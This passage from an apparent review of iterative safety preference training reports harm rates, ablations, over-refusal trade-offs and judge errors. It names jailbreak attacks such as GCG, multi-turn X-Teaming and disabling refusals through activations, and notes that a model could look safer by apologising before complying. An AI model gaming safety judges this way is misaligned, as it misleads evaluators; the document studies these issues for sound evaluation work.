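| Ministral-3-14B | 2 | 85.15% → 2.60% | 53.50% → 3.00% | 100% → 27.7% | 96.0% → 93.2% |
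| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 3 | 35.15% → 0.70% | 33.25% → 2.00% | 98.7% → 37.7% | 96.4% → 98.4% |
| Safin-1 | 1 | 2.10% → 0.35% | 0.25% → 0.25% | 64.8% → 43.4% | 88.4% → 85.6% |

WildJailbreak also supplied the requests behind the training attacks, but its test prompts were separate. X-Teaming is an attack in which language models plan a conversation of up to seven turns and adapt it to the target's replies. The target models had not trained against X-Teaming, and it succeeded far more often than the single prompts did.

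### Forgetting between rounds

Training on new examples can weaken behaviour that a model learned earlier, a problem known as forgetting. A developer who tests only on the latest attacks can miss it.

Zheng and colleagues report an example of harm rising in the second round for Qwen3.6-27B. A short trial with one type of attack data looked promising, so the program trained the model on about four times as many examples. Attacks that interfere with the model's reasoning then succeeded on 13 of 50 requests, up from 8 in the short trial. The model's score for following instructions was 92%, compared with 98% before the first round, so the program rejected this version. The larger run also used a different mix of examples and more updates, so its size may not have caused the increase in harm.

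The program then used the rejected version as the starting point for reinforcement learning. After 20 steps, the attacks succeeded on 2 of the 50 requests and instruction-following had recovered to 96%, so the program kept this version. After 50 steps, the attacks succeeded on 4. With so few requests, the difference between 2 and 4 may be chance, but the example shows that a harm rate can both fall and rise within a single round.

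The first and last rates for Qwen do not show these reversals because the program discards updates that fail its checks. A published series of accepted models will therefore look smoother than the training that produced it. Choosing the best of several candidates on a small validation set also favours some that scored well by chance. The final WildJailbreak test reduces this problem because it uses 2,000 separate prompts.

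Developers can limit forgetting by mixing earlier examples into each new round, a technique called replay. In DeepSeek's third round, a fifth of the 8,400 training examples came from earlier safety training, and another fifth were general tasks. In Ministral's second round, 484 of the 1,088 examples came from earlier safety training. Ministral's score on GPQA-Diamond, a test of difficult science questions, still fell from 71.2% to 66.2% over the whole process. The program did not check for this kind of loss when selecting which updates to keep.

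MART's target model became slightly less helpful over the four rounds, with the fourth version scoring 3% to 4% lower than the first on the researchers' own helpfulness test. They had added no further helpfulness examples and relied on selecting training responses that were both safe and helpful.

### Large early falls, then levelling

The studies differ in almost every part of their design, so their rates show change within each study and do not rank the methods:

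| Study | Rounds | Judge | First and last result | Reversals and side effects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dai and colleagues, Alpaca-7B | 3 | Crowdworkers | 53.1% → 2.5% | None reported |
| Ge and colleagues, LLaMA-65B | 4 | Safety reward model | 31.4% → 4.8% | Success of new attacks rose in round 2 |
| Wang and colleagues, Mistral-7B | 30 | Llama Guard | 5.9% → 0.4% | More refusals, some possibly justified |
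| Paulus and colleagues, Qwen2.5-7B | Continuous | GPT-4o | 31.6% → 4.7% | Slightly fewer acceptable requests answered |
| Saha and colleagues, four small models | 5 to 8 updates | Automatic harmfulness score | 41.2% average improvement | Small fluctuations between updates |
| Zheng and colleagues, four models | 1 to 3 | GPT-4o | 86.0% → 31.5% on X-Teaming | A rejected Qwen update had more harm than its short trial |

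Where intermediate results are available, most of the improvement comes early. MART's first round accounts for 60% of the total fall in the harm rate on its own test set, and its last round accounts for 4%. In adversarial preference learning, the win rate stopped rising before the last iterations. Zheng and colleagues report that all four of their loops ended because no further update passed the program's checks, although DeepSeek's loop made three updates, which is also the program's default limit on rounds.

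The harm rates level off partly because each round starts from a lower rate. If every round halved the harm rate, a model that started at 32% would go to 16%, 8%, 4% and 2%. The falls would shrink from 16 percentage points to 2, even though each round had the same proportional effect. MART's four rounds cut the harm rate on its own test set by 51%, 34%, 42% and 18%, so the proportional reductions did not decline steadily. On Anthropic's prompts, the reductions were 44%, 34%, 27% and 5%, so the later rounds seem to have been less effective there.

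A shortage of informative pairs also slows progress. If a model gives harmful responses 2.45% of the time and each response is independent, only about 5% of pairs will contain one safe and one harmful response. A developer would need roughly 21,000 comparisons to get 1,000 such pairs, but only 2,000 if half of all responses were harmful. When harm is concentrated in a few prompts, as it was in Safe RLHF, the developer needs even more comparisons.

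Better attacks can produce more useful prompts. The attacker in adversarial preference learning searches for wordings that favour the rejected response, and ReSI uses three attack methods. But if the attacks all come from similar models, they may keep finding similar weaknesses. Ge and colleagues suggested adding human red-teamers or other attack methods once their attacker stopped producing enough useful prompts.

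The judge's errors can also limit how low the measured harm rate goes. If a judge wrongly flags 2% of safe responses, even a perfectly safe model will have a measured harm rate of about 2%. Once the measured rate is this low, further rounds may change it very little, whether or not the model is still improving.

### Several changes in every round

Even with a fixed test and judge, a falling harm rate does not show what made the model safer. Each round usually adds new prompts, responses and labels, as well as more training, and any of these could be responsible.

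The procedure often changes between rounds too. In MART's first round, the researchers generated extra training responses by giving the target model a written safety instruction. They stopped doing this in later rounds because it no longer helped and tended to make the model too cautious. In the last training round, they sampled several answers to each prompt instead of one. The safety instruction may therefore explain part of the large first fall in the harm rate, and the small last fall might have been even smaller without the extra samples.

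DeepSeek's training data changed in a similar way. In the first two rounds, its safety examples included 5,447 harmful requests and 1,273 acceptable ones. The third round had 2,381 harmful requests and 4,339 acceptable ones, along with new attacks and replay. The final model answered more acceptable requests than the original, but the first and last rates are not enough to tell whether the new mix was the reason.

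The overall fall in harm rate can overstate the attacker's contribution. In the study of adversarial preference learning, ordinary DPO on the original prompts, run without an attacker for the same 30 iterations, reduced Mistral's harm rate from 5.88% to 2.12%. This was about 70% of the full method's improvement. The comparison is imperfect because the full method worked best with a drift penalty ten times weaker than the one used for ordinary DPO. A version with the same weak penalty and an attacker that did not learn reached 1.30%, so some of the remaining gain may have come from the weaker penalty.

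Safe RLHF reports a fall in the harm rate from 53.08% to 2.45%, which is ambiguous in the same way. Fresh pairs may have corrected mistakes that the first round missed, or Alpaca-7B may only have needed more training on the first-round pairs. To find out, researchers would have to train a second copy of Alpaca-7B on the first-round pairs alone, for as many updates as Beaver-v3 received, and give both models the same test.

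## Experiments that isolate the cause of the reduction

Researchers separate the possible causes of a falling harm rate by training models that differ in only one respect and giving them the same test. They also have to measure over-refusal, since a model that refused every request would have a harm rate close to zero.

### Fresh pairs in a dataset of the same size

Anthropic's crowdworkers clearly preferred the model from the weekly rounds to one trained only on earlier data. But the newer model also had about 20% more training data and better training settings, including a reward model that could process twice as much text. To remove these differences, Bai and colleagues trained two more policies with identical settings and equal amounts of data.

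The first policy's reward model was trained on about 44,000 comparisons of the original model's responses. The second policy's reward model was trained on the same number of comparisons, split equally between the original model, a version that gave the best of several sampled responses, and the weekly rounds. Crowdworkers clearly preferred the second policy, so neither extra data nor better settings can explain the whole improvement.

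The experiment does not show how much the weekly rounds contributed, because half of the newer comparisons came from best-of-several sampling. The later comparisons may also have had better labels, since the crowdworkers had probably improved. Each policy was trained in a single run on a finished dataset, so the experiment varied the source of the pairs but not the number of training rounds.

A more serious limitation is that both policies were trained only for helpfulness. Anthropic's full dataset could not have supported the same test for harm:

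| Source of the responses | Helpfulness comparisons | Red-teaming comparisons |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 44,000 | 42,000 |
| Best of several samples | 52,000 | 2,000 |
| Weekly rounds | 22,000 | 0 |

About 95% of the red-teaming comparisons used responses from the original model, and the weekly rounds added no more comparisons of this kind. The experiment is good evidence that fresh pairs make a model more helpful, but it does not show that repeated rounds reduce harm.

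### More safety data with the rest held fixed

While developing Llama 2, Meta compared two intermediate versions of the chat model, one trained with adversarial prompts in its RLHF stage and one without. On a safety test, the safety reward model gave the version trained with those prompts generally higher scores and fewer very low ones. Helpfulness scores on ordinary prompts were about the same for both versions.

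Meta trained six models on the same roughly 900,000 helpfulness examples, adding 0%, 1%, 10%, 25%, 50% or 100% of a set of about 100,000 safety examples. As the amount of safety data increased, the average safety score rose and the worst responses gradually disappeared, while the average helpfulness score stayed constant. A steady trend across six models is harder to attribute to chance than a difference between two. The full safety set increased the total data by only about 11%, so the extra volume is unlikely to explain the result.

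Both experiments measured average scores from Meta's own reward models, not harm rates, so over-optimisation could explain part of the rise in safety scores.

It is also unclear whether the six models learned from preference pairs. Meta describes the experiment as varying the safety data in RLHF, but says it followed its recipe for supervised fine-tuning and started from the pretrained model. If the models were trained by supervised fine-tuning, the experiment shows the value of safety data in general, not of preference pairs.

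Bai and colleagues ran a related test on reward models. They fixed the total at 42,000 comparisons and raised the share about harm from 0% to 100% in steps of 10 percentage points. Larger reward models were less sensitive to the mix. In another test, the researchers gave harm comparisons ten times their previous weight, and accuracy on helpfulness fell by 7.4% for a 13-million-parameter reward model but only 1.5% for a 52-billion-parameter one. The best balance of safety and helpfulness data for a small model may therefore be wrong for a large one.

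### The same responses with different labels

Some of the clearest evidence that harm labels themselves make a difference comes from the SafeDPO project. Kim and colleagues used about 27,000 pairs from a PKU-SafeRLHF dataset, which has separate labels for helpfulness and harm. They fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter Alpaca model on the dataset, then used DPO to train one copy on the helpfulness labels and another on the harm labels. The prompts, responses, starting model and training method were the same for both.

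The researchers tested the copies on XSTest's 200 unsafe prompts and 250 acceptable ones, with GPT-5.1 as the judge. The copy trained on helpfulness labels responded harmfully to 85.5% of the unsafe prompts, and the copy trained on harm labels to 18.5%. The full results also include other methods:

| Training | Harm rate on unsafe prompts | Over-refusal on acceptable prompts |
|---|---|---|
| DPO, helpfulness labels | 85.5% | 0% |
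| DPO, helpfulness labels, without pairs whose preferred response was unsafe | 73.5% | 0.4% |
| DPO, harm labels | 18.5% | 4.0% |
| Safe RLHF | 15.5% | 3.2% |
| SACPO | 14.0% | 2.4% |
| P-SACPO | 15.5% | 1.2% |
| SafeDPO | 0% | 12.4% |

SACPO trains a model for helpfulness and safety in separate steps, and P-SACPO is a variant of it. Kim and colleagues downloaded models already trained with these methods, and those models may differ from the others in more than the training method.

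Removing pairs whose preferred response was unsafe lowered the harm rate by only 12 points. SafeDPO goes further by swapping labels, which seems to account for most of its effect. It was already very safe without its extra margin between safe and unsafe responses, and adding the same margin to ordinary DPO did not make it comparably safe.

The table is not enough to rank the methods with harm rates between 14.0% and 18.5%. They differ by at most nine responses on 200 prompts, which could easily be due to chance.

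Part of the gap between the two sets of labels may exist because training on helpfulness labels made the model more harmful than it was before. In *Explaining and Breaking the Safety-Helpfulness Ceiling via Preference Dimensional Expansion*, Huang, Lin and colleagues (2026) report that a Llama 3 model with only supervised fine-tuning responded harmfully to 53.3% of the requests in AdvBench, a collection of harmful instructions. DPO on safety pairs lowered the rate to 9.6%, while DPO on helpfulness pairs raised it to 70.0%. The two sets of pairs differed in their prompts as well as their labels, but the result shows that preference training can reduce or increase harm, depending on what the pairs reward.

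In one of several experiments on parts of Safe RLHF, Dai and colleagues used ordinary RLHF to train a model on the single overall preferences they had collected for first-round responses. The model became notably more helpful, but harm fell much less than with Safe RLHF. The experiment changed more than the preference data, because the Safe RLHF model also had a cost model and a limit on harm.

Another experiment kept the separate labels and compared Safe RLHF's adaptive weight on harm with seven fixed weights: 0.01, 0.5, 1, 2, 5, 10 and 100. The two lowest weights favoured helpfulness at the expense of safety, and the three highest did the reverse. Weights of 1 and 2 balanced the two better, but the improvements were still smaller than with the adaptive weight.

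The researchers also replaced the cost model with a classifier trained only on labels of responses as safe or unsafe. Harm fell much less, which suggests that comparisons between responses add useful information to those labels. However, all these experiments measured how often evaluators preferred each trained model to Alpaca-7B. These win rates show whether harm rose or fell, but not how much the harm rate changed.

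### Imitation as a cheaper alternative

Supervised fine-tuning on safe answers requires neither preference pairs nor a reward model. Bianchi, Suzgun and colleagues (*Safety-Tuned LLaMAs*, 2023) added 100 to 2,000 safety examples to 20,000 general instructions and fine-tuned three models with 7 or 13 billion parameters on the mixture. To create the safety examples, they rewrote harmful questions from Anthropic's red-teaming data as instructions and had GPT-3.5 answer them, mostly with refusals.

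The 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model trained without safety examples gave unsafe responses to 44 of the 50 malicious instructions that the researchers checked by hand. Automatic harmfulness scores began to fall with 100 safety examples and fell substantially with 500 to 1,000, or about 2% to 5% of the training data. Scores on three tests of general knowledge and reasoning hardly changed.

In another test, Bianchi and colleagues changed only the wording of the safety examples. Models trained on questions such as "How do I break into a house?" followed harmful instructions more often than models trained on requests such as "Write a step-by-step guide to breaking into a house." The wording of training prompts can therefore affect a model's safety, even if the underlying requests are the same.

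The study did not include a model trained on preference pairs, so it cannot show whether imitation works as well. Kim and colleagues' human evaluation does not settle this either, because the imitation stage used a dataset that includes unsafe answers, not a selection of safe ones. Five annotators judged two responses from each model to 100 questions. They gave the model trained only by imitation an average safety score of 0.43 out of 1, compared with 0.93 for Safe RLHF and 0.94 for SafeDPO, which both use preference training. A fair comparison would give both methods the same labelling budget and choose the best examples for each.

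Meta first trained Llama 2 to imitate a few thousand safe demonstrations, then switched entirely to preference training with RLHF, partly because the model's safe answers were often more detailed than the ones annotators wrote. Meta made this switch for practical reasons, not because of a controlled comparison.

### The same pairs in a different order

In *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment*, Kumar, Smith and Yadav (2026) tested whether the order of the training pairs affects safety. They started with 92,840 pairs from PKU-SafeRLHF and Anthropic's public data and had GPT-4o-mini check which responses were safe. It classed 82.2% of the preferred responses in PKU-SafeRLHF as unsafe and 87.2% of the rejected responses in Anthropic's data as safe. The researchers kept only the 10,931 pairs with a safe preferred response and an unsafe rejected one.

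The researchers trained three models with 8 or 9 billion parameters, from the Llama, Qwen and Yi families. They used versions without built-in refusals, so the models had to learn safe behaviour from the preference pairs. They trained each model with each method three times, using different random seeds.

To estimate how difficult a pair was, they had the untrained model answer the prompt and measured how similar its answer was to the safe and unsafe responses. The difficulty score is

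*m* = similarity to the safe response − similarity to the unsafe response.

If the similarities are 0.8 and 0.5, *m* is 0.3 and the pair is fairly easy, because the model already answers more like the safe response. If they are 0.4 and 0.7, *m* is −0.3 and the pair is harder.

Kumar and colleagues used this score to divide the pairs into three stages, from easy to hard, and made the latest model the new reference model at the start of each stage. They also used it to order the pairs within a stage, beginning with the easiest and gradually adding harder ones. About half the pairs were available after a quarter of the training steps, and about 71% after half the steps.

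They tested each method separately and both together. Averaged over the three models, the seeds and three collections of harmful requests, the harm rates were:

| | Pairs in random order | Harder pairs added gradually |
|---|---|---|
| One stage, fixed reference model | 23.5% | 13.9% |
| Three stages, updated reference model | 19.1% | 9.9% |

Using three stages lowered the harm rate by about 4 percentage points, and gradually adding harder pairs lowered it by about 9. Each change had about the same effect with or without the other. Ordinary DPO had a larger effect than either, lowering the average harm rate from 84.9% to 23.5%.

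All the methods used the same number of training steps, except the combined method, which used fewer for the Yi model. But the gradual method trained the model more on easy pairs, because they were available for longer, so the benefit may come partly from repeating those pairs and not from the order alone. A fixed order from easy to hard, without the growing pool, gave an average harm rate of 19.3%.

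Repeating each training run with different random seeds showed that the result of a single run can be unreliable. After ordinary DPO, the Qwen model's harm rate on AdvBench averaged 45.9% across three seeds, with a standard deviation of 10.3 points. A researcher with only one run could easily mistake a difference of this size for an effect of the training method.

A smaller experiment varied the number of pairs, with one run for each setting. With the combined method, the Qwen model's average harm rate was 46.0% with half the pairs, 16.1% with three quarters and 4.0% with all of them. Llama's rate stayed between 10% and 13% throughout. Qwen averaged 13.3% with the full data in the main experiment, which divided the data slightly differently, so these figures are rough. They suggest that some models need more pairs than others, but they don't establish how many.

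Ordering the pairs may also have little benefit for models that are already safe. When the researchers trained the original versions of the three models, which still had their built-in refusals, harm rates were very low with or without the new method.

### Harm and over-refusal together

A model with a low harm rate can still be unhelpful, even if it rarely refuses outright. In Meta's human evaluation, the open model Falcon had about as many safety violations as the 34-billion-parameter Llama 2 chat model. But Falcon usually wrote only one or two sentences, and its average rating on a five-point scale that combined safety and helpfulness was 3.88, compared with 4.45 for Llama 2.

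More safety data also increased Llama 2's false refusals, which the average helpfulness score did not reflect. Meta measured these refusals with a classifier on its ordinary helpfulness prompts and on 210 acceptable prompts that looked dangerous, such as a request for a recipe for "Christmas Crack", a type of sweet. With all the safety data, the model wrongly refused only about 0.05% of the ordinary prompts but far more of the dangerous-looking ones.

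Bianchi and colleagues found the same pattern in models trained by imitation. They tested their models on 50 acceptable prompts from an early version of XSTest, including questions about killing weeds. The model trained with 2,000 safety examples treated more than half of the prompts as dangerous, although its scores on general tests had barely changed. The researchers suggest that the safety data contained too few acceptable requests that resembled harmful ones.

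SafeDPO prevented 31 more harmful responses than Safe RLHF on the 200 unsafe prompts, but it also refused 23 more of the 250 acceptable but suspicious prompts. Whether this trade-off is worthwhile depends on how often users send each kind of prompt. Suppose that, out of 10,000 requests, 100 are like the unsafe prompts and 1,000 are like the acceptable but suspicious ones. Switching from Safe RLHF to SafeDPO would then prevent about 16 harmful responses and cause 92 additional refusals.

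Zhang and colleagues, who developed a risk-aware version of stepwise training, argue that Safe RLHF is often too cautious and that SACPO reduces this problem. In Kim and colleagues' test, SACPO refused fewer acceptable prompts, but only by two out of 250. The risk-aware method gives extra weight to rare, severe harm and also applies its objective token by token, so isolating the cause of any improvement would require testing each change separately. An ordinary harm rate would also be a poor measure of success, because it counts mild and catastrophic harm equally.

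Kumar and colleagues reduced harm without a clear increase in over-refusal. With their combined method, the Llama model refused 0.3% of XSTest's acceptable prompts, the Qwen model none and the Yi model 1.1%. The rates after ordinary DPO were 0.1%, 0% and 1.6%. However, the models' scores on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, fell by 0.9 to 3.0 percentage points. The models had started without built-in refusals, so the results may not apply to models that already have them.

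Refusal rates also miss some losses of helpfulness. In Huang and colleagues' study, DPO on safety pairs lowered the model's win rate on ordinary instructions (how often a judge preferred its answers) from the starting model's baseline of 50% to 35.9%.

The researchers then trained for both aims, using pairs chosen from 16, 32 or 64 responses per prompt. When they trained for both at once, the win rate was 53% to 54% and more than 99% of responses to harmful requests were safe. When they trained for one aim after the other, safety was nearly as high but the win rate was only 34% to 46%. Sampling more responses did not consistently improve the results.

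Huang and colleagues argue that the conflict between safety and helpfulness comes from the prompts themselves. If a prompt asks only for something harmful, a safe response can do little to help, however many responses the developer samples. Their method, MORA, combines such a request with an ordinary one, so a good response has to address both. In a test where models learned both aims together, MORA gave safe responses to 96.5% of harmful requests and had a win rate of 79.1%. The two closest competing methods reached 94.0% and 95.0% on safety, with win rates of about 70%.

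A separate experiment kept 10,000 safety pairs fixed and added up to 5,000 combined prompts. The win rate rose steadily to about 73%, while the share of safe responses stayed above 97%. Part of this gain may come from the additional data. MORA also selects its pairs differently from the competing methods, so its advantage does not prove that combining the prompts was the cause.

### Rounds at equal data and compute

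Kim and colleagues changed the labels while keeping the responses fixed, and Dai and colleagues changed the weight on harm while keeping the labels fixed. Kumar and colleagues separated the effect of using stages from that of gradually adding harder pairs. Earlier comparisons on the same prompts suggest that learning from its own responses makes a model safer than learning from those of similar models. The effect of the number of rounds is harder to isolate than these other effects.

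Anthropic's test used fresh responses in a dataset of equal size, but measured helpfulness. Kumar and colleagues measured harm and kept data and training almost equal, but all their pairs existed before training began. Training in three stages still lowered the harm rate by about 4 points. Some of the benefit that developers see from repeated rounds could therefore come from ordering the pairs and updating the reference model rather than from fresh responses.

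A direct test would need three copies of the same starting model. Each would use the same prompts and labellers, 30,000 pairs and an equal number of updates:

- The first would train once on pairs of the starting model's responses.
- The second would use those pairs in three stages, with a new reference model at each stage.
- The third would also train in three stages, but its latest version would write the responses for each new set of 10,000 pairs.

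The difference between the first two copies would measure the effect of stages, and the difference between the last two would measure the effect of fresh responses. Researchers would need to repeat the training with several seeds and measure over-refusal as well as harm.

Researchers would also need a large test set to compare two copies of the model. If the true harm rates are 5% and 3%, and each copy gets a separate random sample of prompts, they would need about 1,500 prompts per copy for an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. Giving both copies the same prompts could reduce that number, but with only 200 prompts researchers would probably miss the difference.

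Researchers could check whether the labellers' standards had shifted between rounds by mixing some earlier pairs into each new batch without telling the labellers. If the labels on the repeated pairs changed, part of the apparent effect of fresh responses could be due to the change in labelling.

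## How the choice of judge changes the harm rate

Even a well-controlled experiment can give misleading results if the judge mislabels responses. Most studies of preference training use automated judges because people take too long to read thousands of responses after every round. These judges make mistakes, and their definitions of harm differ.

### What each kind of judge counts as harm

Keyword matching, the simplest automated judge, checks only for stock refusal phrases. Wan and colleagues tested a widely used list of 37 phrases, which includes "I'm sorry" but also "never" and "is not". Matching against this list therefore counts a burglary guide that advises "never work alone" as a refusal, and a harmless joke containing none of the phrases as a successful attack.

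Safety classifiers are models trained to separate safe text from unsafe text. Llama Guard 3 reads the request and the response and classifies the text as safe or unsafe. The HarmBench classifier checks for a clear instance of the requested behaviour. OpenAI's Moderation service takes only the response as input and has no category for misinformation, so it can fail to flag a convincing fake news story.

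Language models can also act as judges, with instructions that range from a single line to a detailed rubric. Judges given the same written criteria can still disagree. In *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories*, Vishnubhotla, Vajjala and colleagues (2026) gave six models the same questions about a chatbot's responses. The models gave fairly similar safety verdicts on requests about violence and crime, but disagreed about advice in regulated fields such as finance. Only Claude Haiku 4.5 called most of this advice unsafe, on the grounds that it is unsafe for a language model to give such advice at all.

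Human judges also need a rule for what counts as harmful. Wan and colleagues counted instructions for weapons or hacking as harmful even if they would not work, but counted fake news only if it could plausibly cause harm. The labellers for *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026), an audit of automated judges, used a five-point scale and counted partial compliance with heavy caveats as harmful. In *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (2025), OpenAI had reviewers score responses from 0 to 3 for safety without knowing which model wrote them. This prevents favouritism, but it doesn't define which responses are harmful.

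### Eight judges on the same responses

The choice of judge often determines what a study measures, because few researchers state their own definition of harm. Wan and colleagues reviewed 76 papers on red teaming and found that only five developed one. Another 23 adopted an earlier definition, 18 relied on an existing model to classify harm, and 23 gave no definition. Some papers combined approaches.

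To see how much this matters, the researchers attacked two open models from Meta, Llama 2 7B Chat and Llama 3 8B Instruct, with 520 harmful requests each. They used GCG, the attack that adds a string of characters to a request. One researcher labelled all 1,040 responses and found 48 harmful. The team then ran eight automated judges on the same responses:

| Judge | Llama 2 harm rate | Llama 3 harm rate | Agreement with human (κ) | Harmful responses missed (of 48) | Harmless responses flagged (of 992) |
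|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human | 4.2% | 5.0% | – | – | – |
| Refusal phrases | 6.7% | 6.3% | 0.69 | 7 | 27 |
| Llama Guard 3 | 6.7% | 5.8% | 0.79 | 3 | 20 |
| HarmBench classifier | 4.4% | 1.9% | 0.65 | 21 | 6 |
| OpenAI Moderation | 3.5% | 7.7% | 0.21 | 35 | 45 |
| GPT-4o, scores, no stated criteria | 4.6% | 4.6% | 0.65 | 16 | 16 |
| GPT-4o, yes or no, no stated criteria | 4.4% | 5.2% | 0.76 | 10 | 12 |
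| GPT-4o, scores, with criteria | 6.3% | 6.2% | 0.71 | 7 | 24 |
| GPT-4o, yes or no, with criteria | 4.4% | 4.6% | 0.81 | 9 | 8 |

Cohen's kappa (κ), like Fleiss's kappa, corrects for chance agreement. Raw agreement would be misleading because harmful responses are rare. A judge that called every response harmless would match the human labels 95.4% of the time, more often than OpenAI Moderation did (92.3%). Vishnubhotla and colleagues had the same problem when they translated responses into five languages. One judge's safety verdicts on advice matched across languages 98.7% of the time, but Krippendorff's alpha, which also corrects for chance, was only 0.09.

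Two judges disagreed about which model was more vulnerable. The HarmBench classifier gave Llama 2 a higher harm rate, partly because it missed 14 of Llama 3's harmful responses to misinformation requests. OpenAI Moderation gave Llama 3 a higher rate, mostly because it flagged refusals that mentioned bombs or weapons. The human labels showed little difference between the models, and the other six judges' rates for the two models were within one percentage point of each other. After a correction for the number of comparisons, OpenAI Moderation's gap was statistically significant, but the HarmBench classifier's was not.

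Some disagreements between judges came from different definitions of harm, not mistakes. When Llama 3 answered a request for fake news with an absurd story about pirates demanding a victim's underwear, Llama Guard 3 and OpenAI Moderation flagged the story as violent. The HarmBench classifier and one GPT-4o judge treated it as a parody that nobody would believe.

Large effects appeared whichever judge was used. The researchers also disabled the models' refusals by altering their internal activity, and this was far more effective than GCG with every judge, although the estimated gap between the two attacks ranged from 58 to 91 percentage points. If a preference-training study reports a fall in the harm rate from 50% to 3%, the improvement is therefore likely to be real, but a fall from 6% to 4% could depend on the judge.

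The human labels are also an imperfect standard. They came from one annotator, the paper's first author, who wrote the rule after a pilot and settled it before labelling the final responses. Wan and colleagues acknowledge that an annotator who can program may recognise working code but accept a false claim about an unfamiliar country. Another annotator's labels might have changed both the harm rates and the ranking of the judges.

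### When two harm rates are comparable

Chouldechova and colleagues set out two conditions for comparing attack success rates. The first, conceptual coherence, requires both rates to measure the same thing. They describe a study that reported a success rate of 89% for a new attack and 31% for GCG. The new attack drew 392 responses per prompt and used the most harmful-looking one, which by itself raises the rate, while GCG produced only one. They compare this to testing two medical treatments by measuring survival after two years for one and three years for the other.

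Their second condition, measurement validity, requires each rate to accurately reflect the harm it is supposed to measure. Either the prompts or the judge can make a rate inaccurate. In one published set, ten prompts about political activities were supposed to test whether models broke OpenAI's rules. Chouldechova and colleagues found that answering one of them would clearly break the rules, answering two clearly would not, and the other seven were debatable.

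The first condition is easy to meet when comparing one model before and after training, because researchers can repeat the same test. The second is harder because training changes how the model writes. Safety training often teaches a model to apologise, and *Safer or Luckier?* (2025) found that adding an apology to the start of a response shifted some language-model judges' preferences by up to 98%. A model that learned to apologise before complying could therefore look safer without being safer. Judges can also overstate harm. Chouldechova and colleagues cite a study in which two judges often mistook one of Claude 2.1's safe behaviours for harm but rarely made this mistake with other models.

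*A Coin Flip for Safety* measured how much a judge's accuracy can vary. The researchers attacked four open models with 100 harmful requests and collected 6,642 human labels. They tested four published judges on 2,746 responses, half of them harmful. On average, the judges did only slightly better than guessing. For unmodified requests, the HarmBench classifier correctly classified 45% of the responses from Llama 3.1 8B and 58% of those from a 27-billion-parameter Gemma model.

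Automated judges look worse in these figures than they would in an ordinary test. People labelled only responses that another automated judge had already flagged, which excluded most of the obvious refusals. They found 1,437 of the 6,642 responses harmful. The audit is good evidence that judges do poorly on difficult cases, but it does not show how accurate they are across all of a model's responses.

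False alarms matter most when a tester draws many responses per prompt. If a judge wrongly flags 1% of safe responses, a safe model has a 63% chance of at least one false alarm in 100 responses. In one comparison from the audit, an attack that relied on drawing many responses appeared the most successful of those tested, but it was the least successful after a correction for false alarms.

Combining several judges does not reliably solve the problem, because for some requests the four judges in the audit agreed almost unanimously and were consistently wrong.

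### Judging with the reward model used in training

Using the same reward model for training and testing can hide over-optimisation, because any mistakes the reward model makes in training also affect the test. In MART, the safety reward model that helped select the training answers was also the main judge.

Ge and colleagues recognised this risk and asked people to judge the responses as well. On MART's own test set, the harm rates were:

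| Model | Reward model as judge | Human raters |
|---|---|---|
| Before MART | 31.4% | 17.2% |
| After four rounds | 4.8% | 8.0% |
| ChatGPT | 2.9% | 5.7% |
| GPT-4 | 2.7% | 5.6% |
| Llama 2 70B Chat | 2.1% | 4.2% |

The reward model measured an 85% reduction and the human raters about 53%. On Anthropic's harmlessness prompts, the reductions were 74% and 60%. The human ratings support the conclusion that MART made the model safer, but they show a smaller improvement than the reward model's scores do. Both judges ranked the five models in the same order on both sets of prompts.

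Over-optimisation probably does not explain the whole gap. Human raters also found about twice as much harm as the reward model did in responses from ChatGPT and GPT-4, which OpenAI did not train against Meta's reward model. The reward model may miss the subtler harms that remain in well-trained models' responses and overestimate the harm in the cruder responses of untrained models.

Researchers still use judges that are closely related to their training data. *Reward-free Alignment for Conflicting Objectives* (2026) describes models trained on the BeaverTails safety dataset and scored for harm by the BeaverTails project's own cost model. The cost model did not guide the training directly, but a policy and a judge that learn from related labels can make the same mistakes. The researchers also used GPT-5.1 to compare responses, which is a more independent check.

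*Preference Leakage* (2025) shows that language-model judges tend to favour models trained on data written by the judge itself, by a model derived from it or by another member of its family. A developer who uses one version of a model to write safe training responses and another to judge the results may therefore overestimate the improvement.

Comparing a judge's scores with human ratings can reveal the judge's errors. In *Safety Training Modulates Harmful Misalignment Under On-Policy RL* (2026), language models supplied both the training reward and the final harm scores. The three authors rated 150 responses without seeing the judge's scores or knowing which model wrote each response. Krippendorff's alpha, a measure of agreement, was 0.786 between the judge and the human ratings, compared with 0.807 between one person and the other two. The judge rated some kinds of response as less harmful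 than people did, so the researchers used its scores to track changes in harm during training, not to measure absolute levels.

### Correcting for the judge's errors

If researchers know how often a judge makes each kind of mistake, they can estimate the true harm rate. They need the judge's sensitivity, which is the share of harmful responses it catches, and its false-positive rate, the share of harmless responses it wrongly flags. Then

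measured rate = sensitivity × true rate + false-positive rate × (1 − true rate).

In Wan and colleagues' test, Llama Guard 3 missed 3 of 48 harmful responses and wrongly flagged 20 of 992 harmless ones, giving a sensitivity of 93.8% and a false-positive rate of 2.0%. If training lowered a model's true harm rate from 10% to 1%, these errors would make the measured rate fall from 11.2% to 2.9%, so a 90% reduction would be measured as 74%. At the lower rate, about two thirds of the responses that the judge flagged would be harmless.

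Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, recommend reversing the equation:

true rate = (measured rate − false-positive rate) / (sensitivity − false-positive rate).

This turns the measured 2.9% back into 1%. But researchers know the judge's error rates only from a limited number of human labels, and the uncertainty in those rates carries over to the corrected rate. Its standard error is approximately

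√[*m*(1 − *m*)/*n* + (1 − *t*)²*f*(1 − *f*)/*n*₀ + *t*²*s*(1 − *s*)/*n*₁] / (*s* − *f*).

Here *m* is the measured rate, *t* the corrected rate, *s* the sensitivity and *f* the false-positive rate. The test has *n* responses, and people have labelled *n*₀ harmless and *n*₁ harmful responses to check the judge. With 2,000 test responses and Wan and colleagues' labels, the corrected rate of 1% has a 95% confidence interval from 0% to about 2.2%. Even with unlimited test responses, the interval would run from 0.1% to 1.9%, because the false-positive rate would remain uncertain. When harm is rare, having people label more harmless responses can therefore narrow the interval more than enlarging the test.

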